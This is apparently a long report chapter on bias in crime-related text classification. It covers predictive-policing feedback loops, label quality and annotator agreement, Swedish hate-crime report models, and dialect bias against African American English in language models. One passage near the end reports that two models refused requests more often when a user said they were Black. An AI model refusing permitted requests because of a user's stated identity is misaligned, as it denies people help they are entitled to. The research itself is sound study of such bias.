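Suppose one post in ten is a threat in both the north and the south of a town, but past records hold 60 threats from the north and 40 from the south. Analysts can read 100 posts a week. If they divide their reading in proportion to the records, they read 60 posts from the north and 40 from the south, and find six threats a week in the north and four in the south. The north's share of recorded threats stays at 60%, which seems to confirm that the north is worse. If the analysts read only posts from the area with more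 records, they find ten threats a week, all in the north. After ten weeks, the north has 160 of the 200 recorded threats.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that the loop can run away even without such a crude rule. In their model, one officer visits one of two areas each day, chosen at random in proportion to the crimes recorded there so far. A visit to area A uncovers a crime 10% of the time, and a visit to area B 11% of the time. If B has a share *s* of the records, its expected share of the new ones is

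0.11*s* ÷ (0.11*s* + 0.10(1 − *s*))

| B's share of past records | B's share of new records |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 81.5% |
| 95% | 95.4% |

B's share of the new records is always slightly higher than its share of the old ones, so its share keeps rising, and in the long run the officer goes only to B. If patrols were proportional to crime, the officer would go there 52% of the time. If the two areas have equal crime, the split settles at a level that depends on the starting records and on chance.

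Crimes that residents report themselves weaken the feedback loop because they don't depend on where officers patrol. But in simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, patrols still ended up wrongly divided between areas. Ensign and colleagues corrected this by discarding a share of the crimes officers discovered in each area, equal to that area's share of patrols. If 90% of patrols go to one area and 10% to another with equal crime, officers might discover 90 crimes in the first and 10 in the second. Dropping 90% of the first area's records and 10% of the second's leaves nine in each. This correction assumes that officers discover crime, and residents report it, at rates that match the true ones, which often isn't the case.

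Machine-made labels can circulate in a similar way. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied a free Google tool that scores the toxicity of text. Some developers used its scores to remove toxic text from the training data for language models, and others used them to grade the models' output. An early version rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. A developer who used that version for both purposes would delete such sentences from the training data and then give a better grade to a model that avoided them.

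### When the loop grows and when it fades

The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) simulated invented cities to find out which conditions matter. In both simulations described in its *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), only a third of all crimes entered the records, and a police visit made a crime five times as likely to be discovered.

The first simulation had two districts with the same amount of crime, but 80% of patrols started in the second district. When the police followed the recorded proportions, the split stayed at 20 to 80. When a basic machine learning method called naive Bayes made the predictions, all the patrols were in the second district after about 40 weeks. Even when the patrols started out evenly divided, the method amplified chance differences until all the patrols were in one district. This took from 75 weeks to more than 400, and each district ended up with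 all the patrols in five of the ten runs.

FRA then varied the conditions.

| Condition | Effect |
|---|---|
| Residents of both districts report crime at the same rate | The loop weakens |
| Residents report little or nothing, and crime differs between districts | The loop runs away, even without machine learning |
| Crime is nearly equal, but one district reports more than twice as much of it | Most patrols go to the district that reports more, even if it has less crime |
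| Residents report nothing, and crime is easier to see in one district | Patrols go where crime is more visible, even if there is less of it |

The second simulation had 25 areas with equal crime, but the historical records showed more crime in five of them. The police sent most patrols to the areas with the highest predictions. After a year, the predictions had risen for those five areas and fallen for the others, and the difference lasted through the second year. The predictions overestimated crime in the top areas even when the historical records were accurate, so correcting old data is not enough to prevent the problem. Mathematically limiting extreme predictions helped somewhat.

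These simulations don't include human judgment, and real officers might notice that a prediction is absurd. For a text classifier, the closest equivalent to residents' reports is reports of threats that reach the police without the classifier, such as complaints from the people threatened. If speakers of one dialect trust the police less and complain less, those complaints will be a biased source for correcting the classifier.

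Results from newer work with real records are less uniform. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. It compared PredPol, a well-known crime prediction method, with two versions of hot spots policing, which sends officers where past crimes cluster. The eight settings differed in the number of officers, the type of crime, and whether residents' reports counted.

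PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings, and it had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in five or six, depending on the measure. But inequality between individual neighbourhoods grew in all eight settings under PredPol, in six under hot spots policing based on the last month's crimes, and in three under the version based on a longer history. PredPol might therefore lose its advantage over a longer period.

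PredPol shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but mostly towards White ones when it used records of all crimes. The racial gap sometimes narrowed, but only when patrols had started out concentrated on one group and were moving towards the other, so it could widen again in the opposite direction. Semsar and colleagues treated the police records as a complete list of crimes and assumed that residents report crime equally often everywhere. Their results therefore show the bias that an algorithm adds, but cannot measure the bias already in the records.

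Some feedback reduces bias. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulated recommender system with an incorrect assumption about one group. Repeated observation of users' real interests eventually corrected it. Retraining also made the data representative of both groups, though far sooner for one than for the other. The new data in the simulation were accurate, but the police records used to train a classifier may not be.

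### Keeping a sample the classifier did not choose

User corrections collected as new training examples are also a selected sample. *Civil Society in the Loop* (2025) describes a Telegram monitoring tool whose users can mark the classifier's labels as right or wrong, and notes that people are more likely to respond when they disagree with a label. The Polish system's planned retraining on officers' clicks would have the same problem, and officers would seldom correct texts far down the list because they would rarely open them.

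Flagged texts also make a poor test set. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) observes that adding feedback on recommended items to the training data makes the data less representative, and adding it to the test set hides the damage. A threat detector tested only on posts it has flagged would have 100% recall, because the test would exclude the threats it missed.

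Developers can learn what a classifier misses by having people regularly read a random sample of the texts it did not flag. Suppose it flags 200 of 10,000 posts, and analysts find 60 threats among them. They also read a random 500 of the other 9,800 posts and find two threats. Each of the 500 stands for 19.6 posts, so the classifier probably missed about 39 threats, which would make its recall about 61%. Because the sample contained only two threats, the true number missed could be anywhere from about five to 140, and the analysts would need to repeat this for many weeks to get a reliable figure. For retraining, developers can give each of the 500 posts a weight of 19.6, so that unflagged posts count in proportion to their number.

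## Labelling the texts and checking the labels

After developers collect texts, people have to read and label them. In the Chicago projects on gang violence, the researchers needed help labelling the tweets, which mixed African American English with gang vocabulary, emoji and references to people and places that outsiders did not know.

### Who reads the posts

Patton and colleagues hired two young men of colour from a Chicago neighbourhood with high rates of violence. For each of the 800 tweets, the two men wrote down their first reaction, the tone and an explanation of the language. Two social work students and their professor started from these notes when they drew up the codes. To work out why somebody had posted an aggressive tweet, the team looked at what had happened just before it, who had written it and whom it mentioned. They also checked whether it was a joke or a rap lyric. They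 then coded the tweets again.

Chang and colleagues had two annotators read 3,000 of their 4,936 tweets, so the other tweets apparently had only one reader. When the two annotators disagreed, social work researchers settled the label with young people who lived in or next to the dead teenager's community.

Blandfort and colleagues had two trained social work students and two "domain experts" label each of 1,851 tweets with pictures. The experts were Black and Latino men and women who lived in the neighbourhoods the tweets came from and had ties to violence prevention programmes. If the students disagreed, an extra annotation broke the tie.

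The team then asked the experts about a tenth of the tweets on which students and experts had disagreed. Most often, the experts had recognised somebody in the picture and knew that person's reputation or gang, or that the person was dead or in prison. Sometimes they recognised a place, such as a house where people sold drugs. They could also read hand signs. For example, one sign insulted a particular gang, which made a tweet more aggressive than it looked. But the experts considered a raised middle finger neutral, while the students took it as disrespect.

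### Measuring agreement

The usual check on labels is to have two or more people label the same texts and see how often they agree, but many developers skip even this. Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, examined a random sample of papers that used machine learning. Of the 45 that seemed to have collected new human labels, only six reported that more than one person had labelled each item.

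The plain percentage of agreement is misleading when one class is rare. Suppose two annotators each label 50 of 1,000 posts as threats, and 30 of these are the same posts. They agree on those 30 and on 930 harmless posts, or 96% of the total. But two people who each picked 5% of the posts at random would already agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

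Kappa here is (0.96 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The two students in Patton and colleagues' project reached a kappa of 0.62 on the test tweets, which the researchers call moderate. Chang and colleagues report 0.94 for aggression and 0.83 for loss, before disagreements were resolved. If aggression was as common in the 3,000 tweets as in the whole dataset, each annotator marked about 200 as aggressive, and a kappa of 0.94 means they disagreed on only about 22. The rise since 2016 is hard to interpret because the earlier figure covers all three classes together, while the later ones cover each class separately.

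Blandfort and colleagues' annotators agreed far less about aggression. With four or five annotators, there are more chances for someone to disagree, and the pictures may have made the task harder. The group also combined students with residents, and people with the same training probably agree more easily than people with different knowledge.

Careful labelling can also produce a low kappa. Geiger and colleagues advise against relying on such statistics when the classes are very uneven. On one question in their own project, an average of 84% of first answers matched the final label, but Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, was only 0.10.

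### When annotators agree and are wrong

If both students mark every raised middle finger as aggressive, they agree perfectly about those tweets, but the experts would reject all of those labels. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They conclude that agreement is one sign of reliability but not evidence of validity, because annotators can misunderstand a concept in the same way, share a false assumption or follow an unclear instruction to the same wrong answer.

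In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), crowd workers did a different task, checking texts for inconsistencies. Of the texts they unanimously labelled "consistent", 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and reference labels. These workers were unreliable, agreeing overall hardly more than chance would predict. But a developer who kept only the unanimous labels to be safe would still have kept these errors.

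Efforts to raise agreement between labellers can make the labels worse. One researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Her team switched from labelling small pieces of text to whole exchanges because they expected this to raise agreement. After the switch, if a lawyer said five times that a woman "wanted to have sex", the team counted it only once, although the repetition probably affects listeners.

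Mistakes that annotators share can also bias the labels, because they tend to fall on particular kinds of text, such as posts in one dialect. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that annotation errors can bias the conclusions researchers draw from labels even when accuracy and agreement are high.

Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of bad labels. The examples here apply them to labelling threats.

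| Source | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A tired annotator marks every post with the word "kill" | Retrain the annotator or give feedback |
| Ambiguity | The instructions do not mention posts that quote somebody else's threat | Improve the instructions or the classes |
| Impossibility | The post comments on a picture that the annotator cannot see | Supply the picture or drop the post |
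| Subjectivity | Annotators differ over whether a boast about a fight is threatening | Improve the instructions or the classes |
| Identity | Students, or a language model, stand in for residents whose judgment the developer wanted | Replace the annotators |

Several of these can produce the same low kappa, so a developer cannot tell from the number alone what to fix. Harvey and colleagues cite research that found managers often blamed annotators for widespread disagreement and refused to pay them, when the instructions or the data were more likely to be the cause.

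Giving annotators some of the same texts again a few weeks later can help show why they disagree. Annotators who contradict themselves are probably making careless mistakes. Those who are consistent but differ from one another probably hold different views or know different things. Researchers rarely run this check. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that did, out of more than 80,000 in NLP.

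Retesting can't reveal a misreading that all the annotators share, because they will repeat it. To find one, somebody with the relevant knowledge has to reread a sample that includes texts on which the annotators agreed. Blandfort and colleagues' review covered only disagreements, so it could not have caught a tweet that students and experts had misread in the same way.

### Combining two annotators' answers

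When two annotators disagree about a text, the developer needs a rule for the final label. In the Polish border guard's corpus, a snippet counted as "interesting" if at least one annotator said so. Nowakowski and Jassem don't report how closely the annotators agreed, so readers can't tell how many errors this rule let in. A calculation with invented error rates gives a rough idea.

Suppose that two annotators label 100,000 snippets, of which 1,300 are truly interesting. Each annotator recognises 80% of the interesting snippets and wrongly marks 0.5% of the 98,700 harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that at least one of them marks a given harmless snippet is 1 − 0.995 × 0.995, or about 1%. The probability that both mark it is 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.0025%.

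| Rule | Interesting snippets found | Interesting snippets missed | Harmless snippets marked | Share of positive labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator alone | 1,040 | 260 | 494 | 32% |
| At least one of two | 1,248 | 52 | 985 | 44% |
| Both | 832 | 468 | 2 | 0.3% |
| A third annotator settles disagreements | 1,165 | 135 | 7 | 0.6% |

Under the "at least one" rule, 2.23% of the snippets get the positive label, the same share as in the Polish corpus. Because this class is so small, an error rate of half a percent is enough to make close to half of the positive labels wrong. The two annotators' kappa would be only 0.54, even though they would agree on 98.6% of the snippets.

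If the Polish labels contain errors like these, the errors also distort the test results. HerBERT, the best of the Polish models, did not flag 100 of the 315 test snippets labelled positive, but some of those 100 may have been harmless and therefore classified correctly.

A third annotator would need to read only the 1,398 disputed snippets. But these would include the hardest ones, so the annotator would make more mistakes on them than on the rest.

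The assumption that annotators err independently is doubtful too. In a case study of human labelling, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that much of the disagreement came from stable differences between annotators, such as how strict each one was, and from consistent patterns in who agreed with whom. If half of each annotator's false marks fell on the same snippets, the "both" rule would remove the errors that only one annotator made but keep the shared ones. It would then leave 247 harmless snippets with a positive label (23% of the positive class) instead of two. These would be the texts that look criminal to any outsider, such as posts in slang that neither annotator knows.

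The best rule for combining annotators' labels depends on what happens after a text is flagged. Blandfort and colleagues counted a tweet as aggressive if any annotator had marked it, because they wanted a first filter for social workers and feared that a majority vote would miss important tweets. Under this rule, 457 tweets counted as aggressive, compared with 185 under a majority vote.

But the rule also meant that the students' label was kept whenever only the students saw aggression. In one of the classifiers trained on these labels, the strongest sign of aggression in the text was the middle finger emoji. The experts had judged the gesture neutral in pictures, so the classifier may have learned a mistake they had already pointed out.

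Discussion can settle cases that no voting rule gets right. Geiger and colleagues had at least four people look for details in each of 200 papers. Most disagreements arose because some of them had spotted a passage that the others had missed, and the others usually changed their answers once somebody pointed it out. A majority vote would have discarded the right answer whenever only one person had seen the passage. Developers should store each annotator's answer with the final label, so that they can change the rule for combining answers later without having the texts reread.

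### Swedish police reports and hate crimes

For many years, experts in Sweden have checked police officers' hate crime labels. Most offences there can count as hate crimes if one of the offender's motives was to insult a person or group on grounds such as ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation, and a court can treat that motive as an aggravating circumstance. Hate crime has no offence code of its own, so the reporting software prompts officers to record whether they suspect a hate motive.

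For the national statistics, experts at Brå, the Swedish National Council for Crime Prevention, reread every report that officers have flagged. The experts have degrees in fields such as law and criminology, follow detailed guidelines and discuss difficult cases together. *Classifying Hate* (Sargeant, Waldetoft and Magnusson, 2025) uses their answers as the reference labels but does not report how often the experts agree.

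The officers' labels were poor. They flagged about 6,300 reports in 2020 and 4,800 in 2022, out of roughly 1.5 million a year, and the experts upheld 54% and 56% of these flags. This was still better than in Brå's first comparison, published in 2009, when the experts and the police gave the same classification in only 5% of cases. Some officers seem to have flagged reports in response to political slogans, such as references to "Antifa" in graffiti. Others probably flagged too few reports. Earlier research in Stockholm found that officers believed a hate motive had to be very clear and the only motive, which is stricter than the law.

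Sargeant and colleagues tested a Swedish language model they had trained on the experts' labels from earlier years. On the flagged reports from 2022, the model was more precise than the police for almost every common type of offence. For one category of harassment, the experts upheld 72% of the police's flags and 95% of the model's. The exception was agitation against a population group, which is a hate crime by definition and so left little to judge. There, the experts upheld 92.9% of the police's flags and 94.0% of the model's.

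This comparison favours the model because the experts read only reports that an officer had flagged. The officers had to identify hate crimes among all reports, while the model only had to find the officers' mistakes among the flagged ones.

The next table lists every combination of answers for 2022. The counts for flagged reports are derived from the paper's figures and the 2,695 hate crimes that Brå confirmed that year. The paper's summary table appears to swap the terms "false positive" and "false negative", so the table here describes each outcome in words.

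| Police | Model | Experts | Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate crime | Hate crime | Hate crime | Police and model are both right | about 2,500 |
| Hate crime | Hate crime | Not | Police and model both raise a false alarm | about 350 |
| Hate crime | Not | Not | The model corrects a false alarm by the police | about 1,743 |
| Hate crime | Not | Hate crime | The model misses a hate crime that the police found | 195 |
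| Not | Hate crime | No label | Unknown | 6,568 |
| Not | Not | No label | Unknown | about 1.45 million |

### What the model got wrong

Sargeant and colleagues read samples of the reports on which the police, the model and the experts disagreed. They found that the model relied heavily on slurs and sometimes treated other words as slurs. It flagged a report containing the word "dumskalle" ("dumbhead") as a hate crime, with a probability of 64%. The model splits long words into pieces, and the piece "-skalle" also occurs in "svartskalle" ("blackhead"), a slur for dark-skinned people. When the researchers deleted only "-skalle" from the report, the probability fell to 5%.

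The model also has only the officer's account of the event to work from. One false alarm was a report containing the words "might be hate crime", which probably led the model to flag it. The model can also miss a hate crime if an officer who doubts that racism played a part leaves a racist insult out of the report.

Of 50 reports that the police and the model had both wrongly flagged, 12 concerned burnings of the Quran. Swedish law strongly protects freedom of expression, and the authorities have often interpreted these protests as opinions about Islam rather than attacks on Muslims as a group. A protest that adds incitement against an ethnic group may still qualify. An annotator needs legal knowledge to label these reports correctly, and a short police report may not contain the deciding facts. Many burnings took place in Stockholm that year, which may partly explain why both the police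 and the model were least precise there.

Many Muslims may well regard a burning as hateful whether or not it breaks the law. The experts' label records a legal judgment, so it would be the wrong reference label for a tool meant to find people who feel threatened and offer them support. In the Chicago projects, by contrast, the residents were the best judges because the task was to interpret a post rather than decide whether it broke the law.

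The model was particularly poor at detecting hate crimes against the Sámi, an indigenous people of northern Scandinavia and Russia. Of the 50 missed hate crimes that the researchers read, three were against Sámi people. The insults often depend on context. For example, "lapp" is a derogatory word for a Sámi person but also means "patch" or "note". Some offenders kill or injure reindeer because they resent Sámi herding rights, and a report of a dead reindeer may not contain any insult.

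Sargeant and colleagues also blame a shortage of examples. Brå did not record anti-Sámi hate crimes separately until 2014, and had recorded only 67 by 2022. Earlier cases were probably recorded under the general category of xenophobia. But the model only had to learn "hate crime" or "not hate crime", and those cases would have been labelled correctly as hate crimes under either category, so the late change did not necessarily deprive the model of examples. It did make the older cases impossible to count, and it left the researchers with very few cases for checking how the model classifies crimes against this group.

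A similar shortage may explain the model's weaker results on transphobic hate crimes, of which the training data had 511 confirmed cases.

### Reports that no expert read

The experts' labels also depend on how reports are selected. Until 2019, Brå searched all police reports for certain keywords and had experts read a random half of the matches. Since 2020, the experts have read only the reports that officers flagged. The old method missed hate crimes whose reports contained no keyword, and the new one misses those that officers don't recognise. Both methods could miss a hate crime that involves killing reindeer.

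The change also makes it hard to measure recall. The model found about 93% of the hate crimes among the police-flagged reports from 2022, but nobody knows how many hate crimes the other reports contain. Sargeant and colleagues read 100 of the 6,568 reports that the model had flagged and the police had not. They judged that 35 were hate crimes and 52 were not, and they could not decide about the other 13.

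If that sample is typical, the model found about 2,300 hate crimes that officers had overlooked (between 1,700 and 2,900, given the small sample), but most of its flags on these reports were wrong or doubtful. Across all reports, whether or not officers had flagged them, the model's precision in 2022 was between 51% and 60%, depending on how many of the unclear cases were hate crimes. That is about the same as the police's 56% and far below the 95% for harassment. The model's advantage is that it found many more hate crimes, about 4,800 compared with the officers' 2,695.

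Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson (2025) used the same police data and a slightly different model in *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data*. Their model had an F1 of about 0.96 on the flagged reports. They estimated an F1 of 0.80 for all reports from 2022, after one of them read a sample of the unflagged reports. About half of the 200 reports that only the model had flagged seemed to be hate crimes.

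They also estimated how many hate crimes the police had missed. They drew 200 reports, with each report's chance of selection proportional to its score, and weighted each hate crime they found to correct for that chance. This gave an estimate of 6,051 hate crimes in 2022, with a margin of error from 4,955 to 7,147, which means officers had failed to flag an estimated 2,260 to 4,452. Because only about four reports in 1,000 are hate crimes, a simple random sample would have needed about 28,000 reports to be as precise.

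The method still depends on a human reader, in this case one of the researchers rather than a Brå expert. It is also least reliable for the hate crimes the model misses. These have very low scores, so a sample of 200 will usually contain none of them, and if one does turn up, its very large weight pushes the estimate far too high.

Missing labels affected the training data too. Waldetoft and colleagues added 50,000 randomly chosen reports that no expert had read and labelled them all "not hate crime". At a rate of four in 1,000 or less, up to about 200 of these labels were wrong. That is few compared with the 49,351 confirmed hate crimes in the training data, but some would be the kinds of hate crime that keyword searches and officers miss, and the wrong labels train the model to miss them too.

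*Hate crimes reported to the police in 2024* (Medhane and Lejonstad, 2026) explains that the official statistics still cover only reports that the police flagged and Brå confirmed. Brå's press release about the same figures, *Anmälda hatbrott i skolan har ökat något*, gives 2,731 confirmed reports for 2024, almost the same as the 2,695 for 2022. The total could also have stayed level if hate crimes had become more common and officers had failed to flag a larger share of them. To find out whether this happened, Brå's experts would have to read a sample of unflagged reports from both years.

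## Using a pretrained language model to judge criminality

Developers can now skip collecting and labelling texts about crime, which can take months. A general language model will answer a question such as "Is the author of this post dangerous?" without any labelled examples.

A pretrained language model's verdict still depends on its training data. The model first learned to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. Its developers then usually trained it on human feedback to give the kinds of answers people preferred. The text and feedback take the place of labelled crime data, but nobody selected them for judging crime, and nobody can look up the label behind a particular verdict.

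*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites a finding that African American English (AAE) makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major pretraining datasets. Automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove a disproportionate amount of it. The paper also cites evidence that reward models, which stand in for human raters during feedback training, often rate texts in AAE lower.

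### Matched guise probing

Sociolinguists have long used the "matched guise" technique, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. In one experiment, listeners judged a Black speaker who gave an alibi as more criminal and less trustworthy when the speaker used African American English (AAE).

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the technique for language models and called it matched guise probing:

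1. Take a tweet in AAE, such as one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and a version in Standard American English (SAE) that begins "I am so happy".
2. Put each version into an unfinished sentence, such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be".
3. Record the probability the model gives to each possible next word, such as "lazy" or "intelligent".
4. Divide the probability after the AAE version by the probability after the SAE version, take the logarithm, and average the results over all the pairs.

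The prompt does not mention race. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.3% after the AAE version and 0.2% after the SAE version, the ratio is 1.5 and its logarithm is about 0.41. A positive average means the model associates the word more with AAE.

The researchers used 2,019 such pairs. They also used 2,000 unrelated tweets, half in each dialect, because people who speak different dialects often write about different things.

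For the questions about crime, the researchers wrote a prompt in which a person was accused of an unspecified crime, quoted the tweet as the person's statement, and ended with "He should be" (or "She" or "They"). The researchers then compared the model's probabilities for "convicted" and "acquitted". In a second experiment, the person had committed first-degree murder, and the researchers compared the probabilities for "life" and "death".

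A model may give "convicted" or "acquitted" a higher probability regardless of the tweet, so the researchers divided each word's probability by its probability without a tweet. Suppose "convicted" has a probability of 6% without a tweet and 5% with one, while "acquitted" stays at 2%. The tweet lowered the probability of "convicted" but not of "acquitted", so the result counts as an acquittal, even though "convicted" is still more probable.

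### Convictions and death sentences

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models. Overall, the models convicted 68.7% of the time after a tweet in AAE and 62.1% after one in SAE. They chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for AAE and 22.8% for SAE. An earlier version of the article, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), gives the rates for each model.

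| Model | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, SAE | Death, AAE | Death, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| T5 | not tested | not tested | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

The overall conviction rates mostly reflect GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the two oldest models in that test, both from 2019. The published test statistics imply that GPT-2 gave about 36,000 verdicts per dialect and RoBERTa about 18,000, together about 98% of the total, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each gave only about 600. The gap in conviction rates between dialects was 18 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 14.5 for GPT-4, both more than twice the overall gap of 6.6.

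Some model versions showed no gap between the dialects, or a gap in the opposite direction. The largest GPT-2 predicted conviction equally often for speakers of AAE and SAE. The smaller RoBERTa predicted a death sentence less often for AAE (24.6%) than for SAE (28.8%), as did one of the smaller versions of T5 (11.1% and 16.5%). Hofmann and colleagues connect these reversals with a broader trend for larger models to have stronger negative associations with AAE.

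These results describe older models, since even the GPT-4 version dates from 2023. The courtroom task was also artificial. The tweets did not come from trials, and a remark about a bad dream is not evidence of a crime, but the test had no way to record "there is no evidence". The scores were corrected for each word's usual probability, so 68.7% is not the share of people a model would convict if asked for a verdict. Only the difference between the dialects is informative. Hofmann and colleagues oppose using language models in court, and designed the task to isolate the effect of dialect when there is no evidence. Dialect might matter much less when the evidence is strong.

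*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) uses a more realistic design to study decisions about consumer complaints. Two language models rewrite each real complaint in 36 ways, as if written by people who differ in age, location, education and social status, while keeping every fact. Researchers could do the same with witness statements or reports to the police. However, a model writing as a poor or rural person may add its own stereotypes, so people from those groups would need to check the rewrites.

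### Language models as annotators

Many developers use a language model to label posts for training a smaller classifier, rather than to judge people directly. The classifier then learns any dialect bias in the labels.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, between January and March 2026. Törnberg wrote 35 short texts (15 introductions and 20 messages), each in both SAE and AAE, and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them. The table shows the difference between the two versions in how often the models answered yes.

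| Question | AAE minus SAE, in percentage points | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer educated? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer hireable? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Does the text express anger? | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

Of these, anger and toxicity are the closest to a threat detector's task, and they have the smallest gaps. The anger gap was statistically significant in only nine models. But if the toxicity gap held for 1,000 posts in AAE, the models would label about 90 more of them toxic than if they had been written in SAE. A developer who checks a small sample of the models' labels against human labels could easily miss this difference, especially without comparing the dialects.

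Törnberg's texts were invented, and he added AAE features to them systematically. Real posts may contain fewer of these features, and Hofmann and colleagues found that sentences with at least three AAE features evoked stereotypes more than twice as strongly as sentences with one. The gaps for real posts could therefore be smaller.

Real tweets can show whether such labels are wrong if people who know the dialect judge them. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance et al., 2025) used 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of them with many AAE features. Only Black annotators fluent in AAE labelled that half. Among tweets that were not angry, SpanEmo, a popular BERT-based emotion classifier, found anger in 60% of those with many AAE features and 25% of the others. GPT-4o mini's false positive rate for anger was 2.8 times as high on the tweets with many AAE features, and it missed joy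 in them four times as often.

If AAE speakers had posted more angry tweets, the number of correct flags would have risen, but not necessarily the false positive rate. That rate could still rise if more of their harmless tweets sounded almost angry, because the study did not match the tweets by content. Swearing seems to explain part of the gap. Dorn and colleagues counted two kinds of profanity as features of AAE, and these affected the labels from the models and from annotators who did not speak AAE more than the labels from AAE speakers. The reference labels came from only three AAE speakers, and one person alone labelled about a quarter of the tweets in their half.

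### One post at a time or two together

An analyst may ask a model to rank posts by how threatening they are, which means comparing them. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether comparison affects dialect bias. Three models rated the 2,019 tweet pairs from Hofmann and colleagues' study from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including aggression and rudeness. The models rated each tweet separately in one condition and saw both versions of a tweet together in the other.

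The models rated the AAE versions less favourably in both conditions, but the gap was generally wider when they rated the two versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the gap grew by an average of 52%, measured as Cohen's d (the average difference between two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences). It also widened for most traits with Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o mini, but not consistently with other versions of Llama.

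The experiment probably exaggerates the effect dialect would have in a real queue of posts, because its paired tweets have the same meaning and differ almost only in dialect. Real posts also differ in meaning, and a clear threat should stand out whatever its dialect. Dialect may matter most among the many vague posts in the middle of a ranking.

### Dialect and stated identity

Testing a model for racial bias by stating an author's race, or by changing a name from Emily to Lakisha, can miss bias against dialect. The words GPT-4 associated most strongly with Black people included "intelligent" and "brilliant" when prompts mentioned race, but "suspicious" and "aggressive" when prompts contained African American English without mentioning race. Hofmann and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback, had more favourable associations than GPT-3 when prompts stated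 race, but they found no significant difference between the models' associations with dialect.

Törnberg found a similar contrast in hiring. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names, by an average of three percentage points, but rated writers of AAE as much less hireable. However, 18 of the models rated texts with Black names as more aggressive, by an average of only about one percentage point, and the difference was significant in just one model.

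Haq and Saldías also found that stated identity and dialect had different effects, though they measured the answers users received rather than judgments about them. Two models refused more often when a user claimed to be Black, but almost never refused when the request was in African American English (AAE).

Kondapally and colleagues found that telling the models which dialect each tweet was in had mixed effects. The label widened the gap when DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rated tweets side by side, but narrowed it when DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B rated tweets one at a time. The label named a dialect rather than a race, and the tweets themselves still contained the dialect. A developer therefore has to test the effects of both the wording of the posts and any information about the author that the prompt will include.

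### Prejudice, unfamiliarity or content

A model might rate African American English (AAE) unfavorably because its training text contains stereotypes about AAE speakers, because that text contains little AAE, or because the AAE texts it rates differ in content from those in the other dialect. Adding AAE to the training data should help if the cause is unfamiliarity, but it could leave the stereotypes in place.

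Researchers measure unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) compared perplexity with bias on 260 sentences in SAE, AAE, Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English, a formal variety. Ten models with downloadable weights judged the speakers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates.

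| Variety | Average perplexity | Probability of negative words, compared with SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Standard English | 46 | about 15% lower |
| SAE | 71 | baseline |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 195 | about 13% higher |
| AAE | 243 | about 17% higher |

The models assigned more negative words to the varieties that were harder to predict, which suggests that unfamiliarity matters. But the comparison covers only four varieties, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence. The favourable result for Nigerian Standard English shows that the models do not penalise every variety spoken by Black people. When judged as neighbours, its speakers were less likely than speakers of SAE to get negative words, though they were also slightly less likely to get positive ones.

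Familiarity cannot easily explain which words became more likely. As neighbours, speakers of AAE were 74% more likely to be called "shady", while the biggest increase for Nigerian Pidgin was in "foreign". As roommates, speakers of Nigerian Pidgin were 47% more likely to be called "dangerous". But Nigerian Pidgin also raised the probability of positive words, and of opposites such as "loud" and "quiet", which looks more like difficulty processing the dialect than a consistent stereotype. Abdullah and Orji also changed trivial details, such as whether a person liked red or blue, and found that the average effects of dialect were only modestly larger than the effects of these changes.

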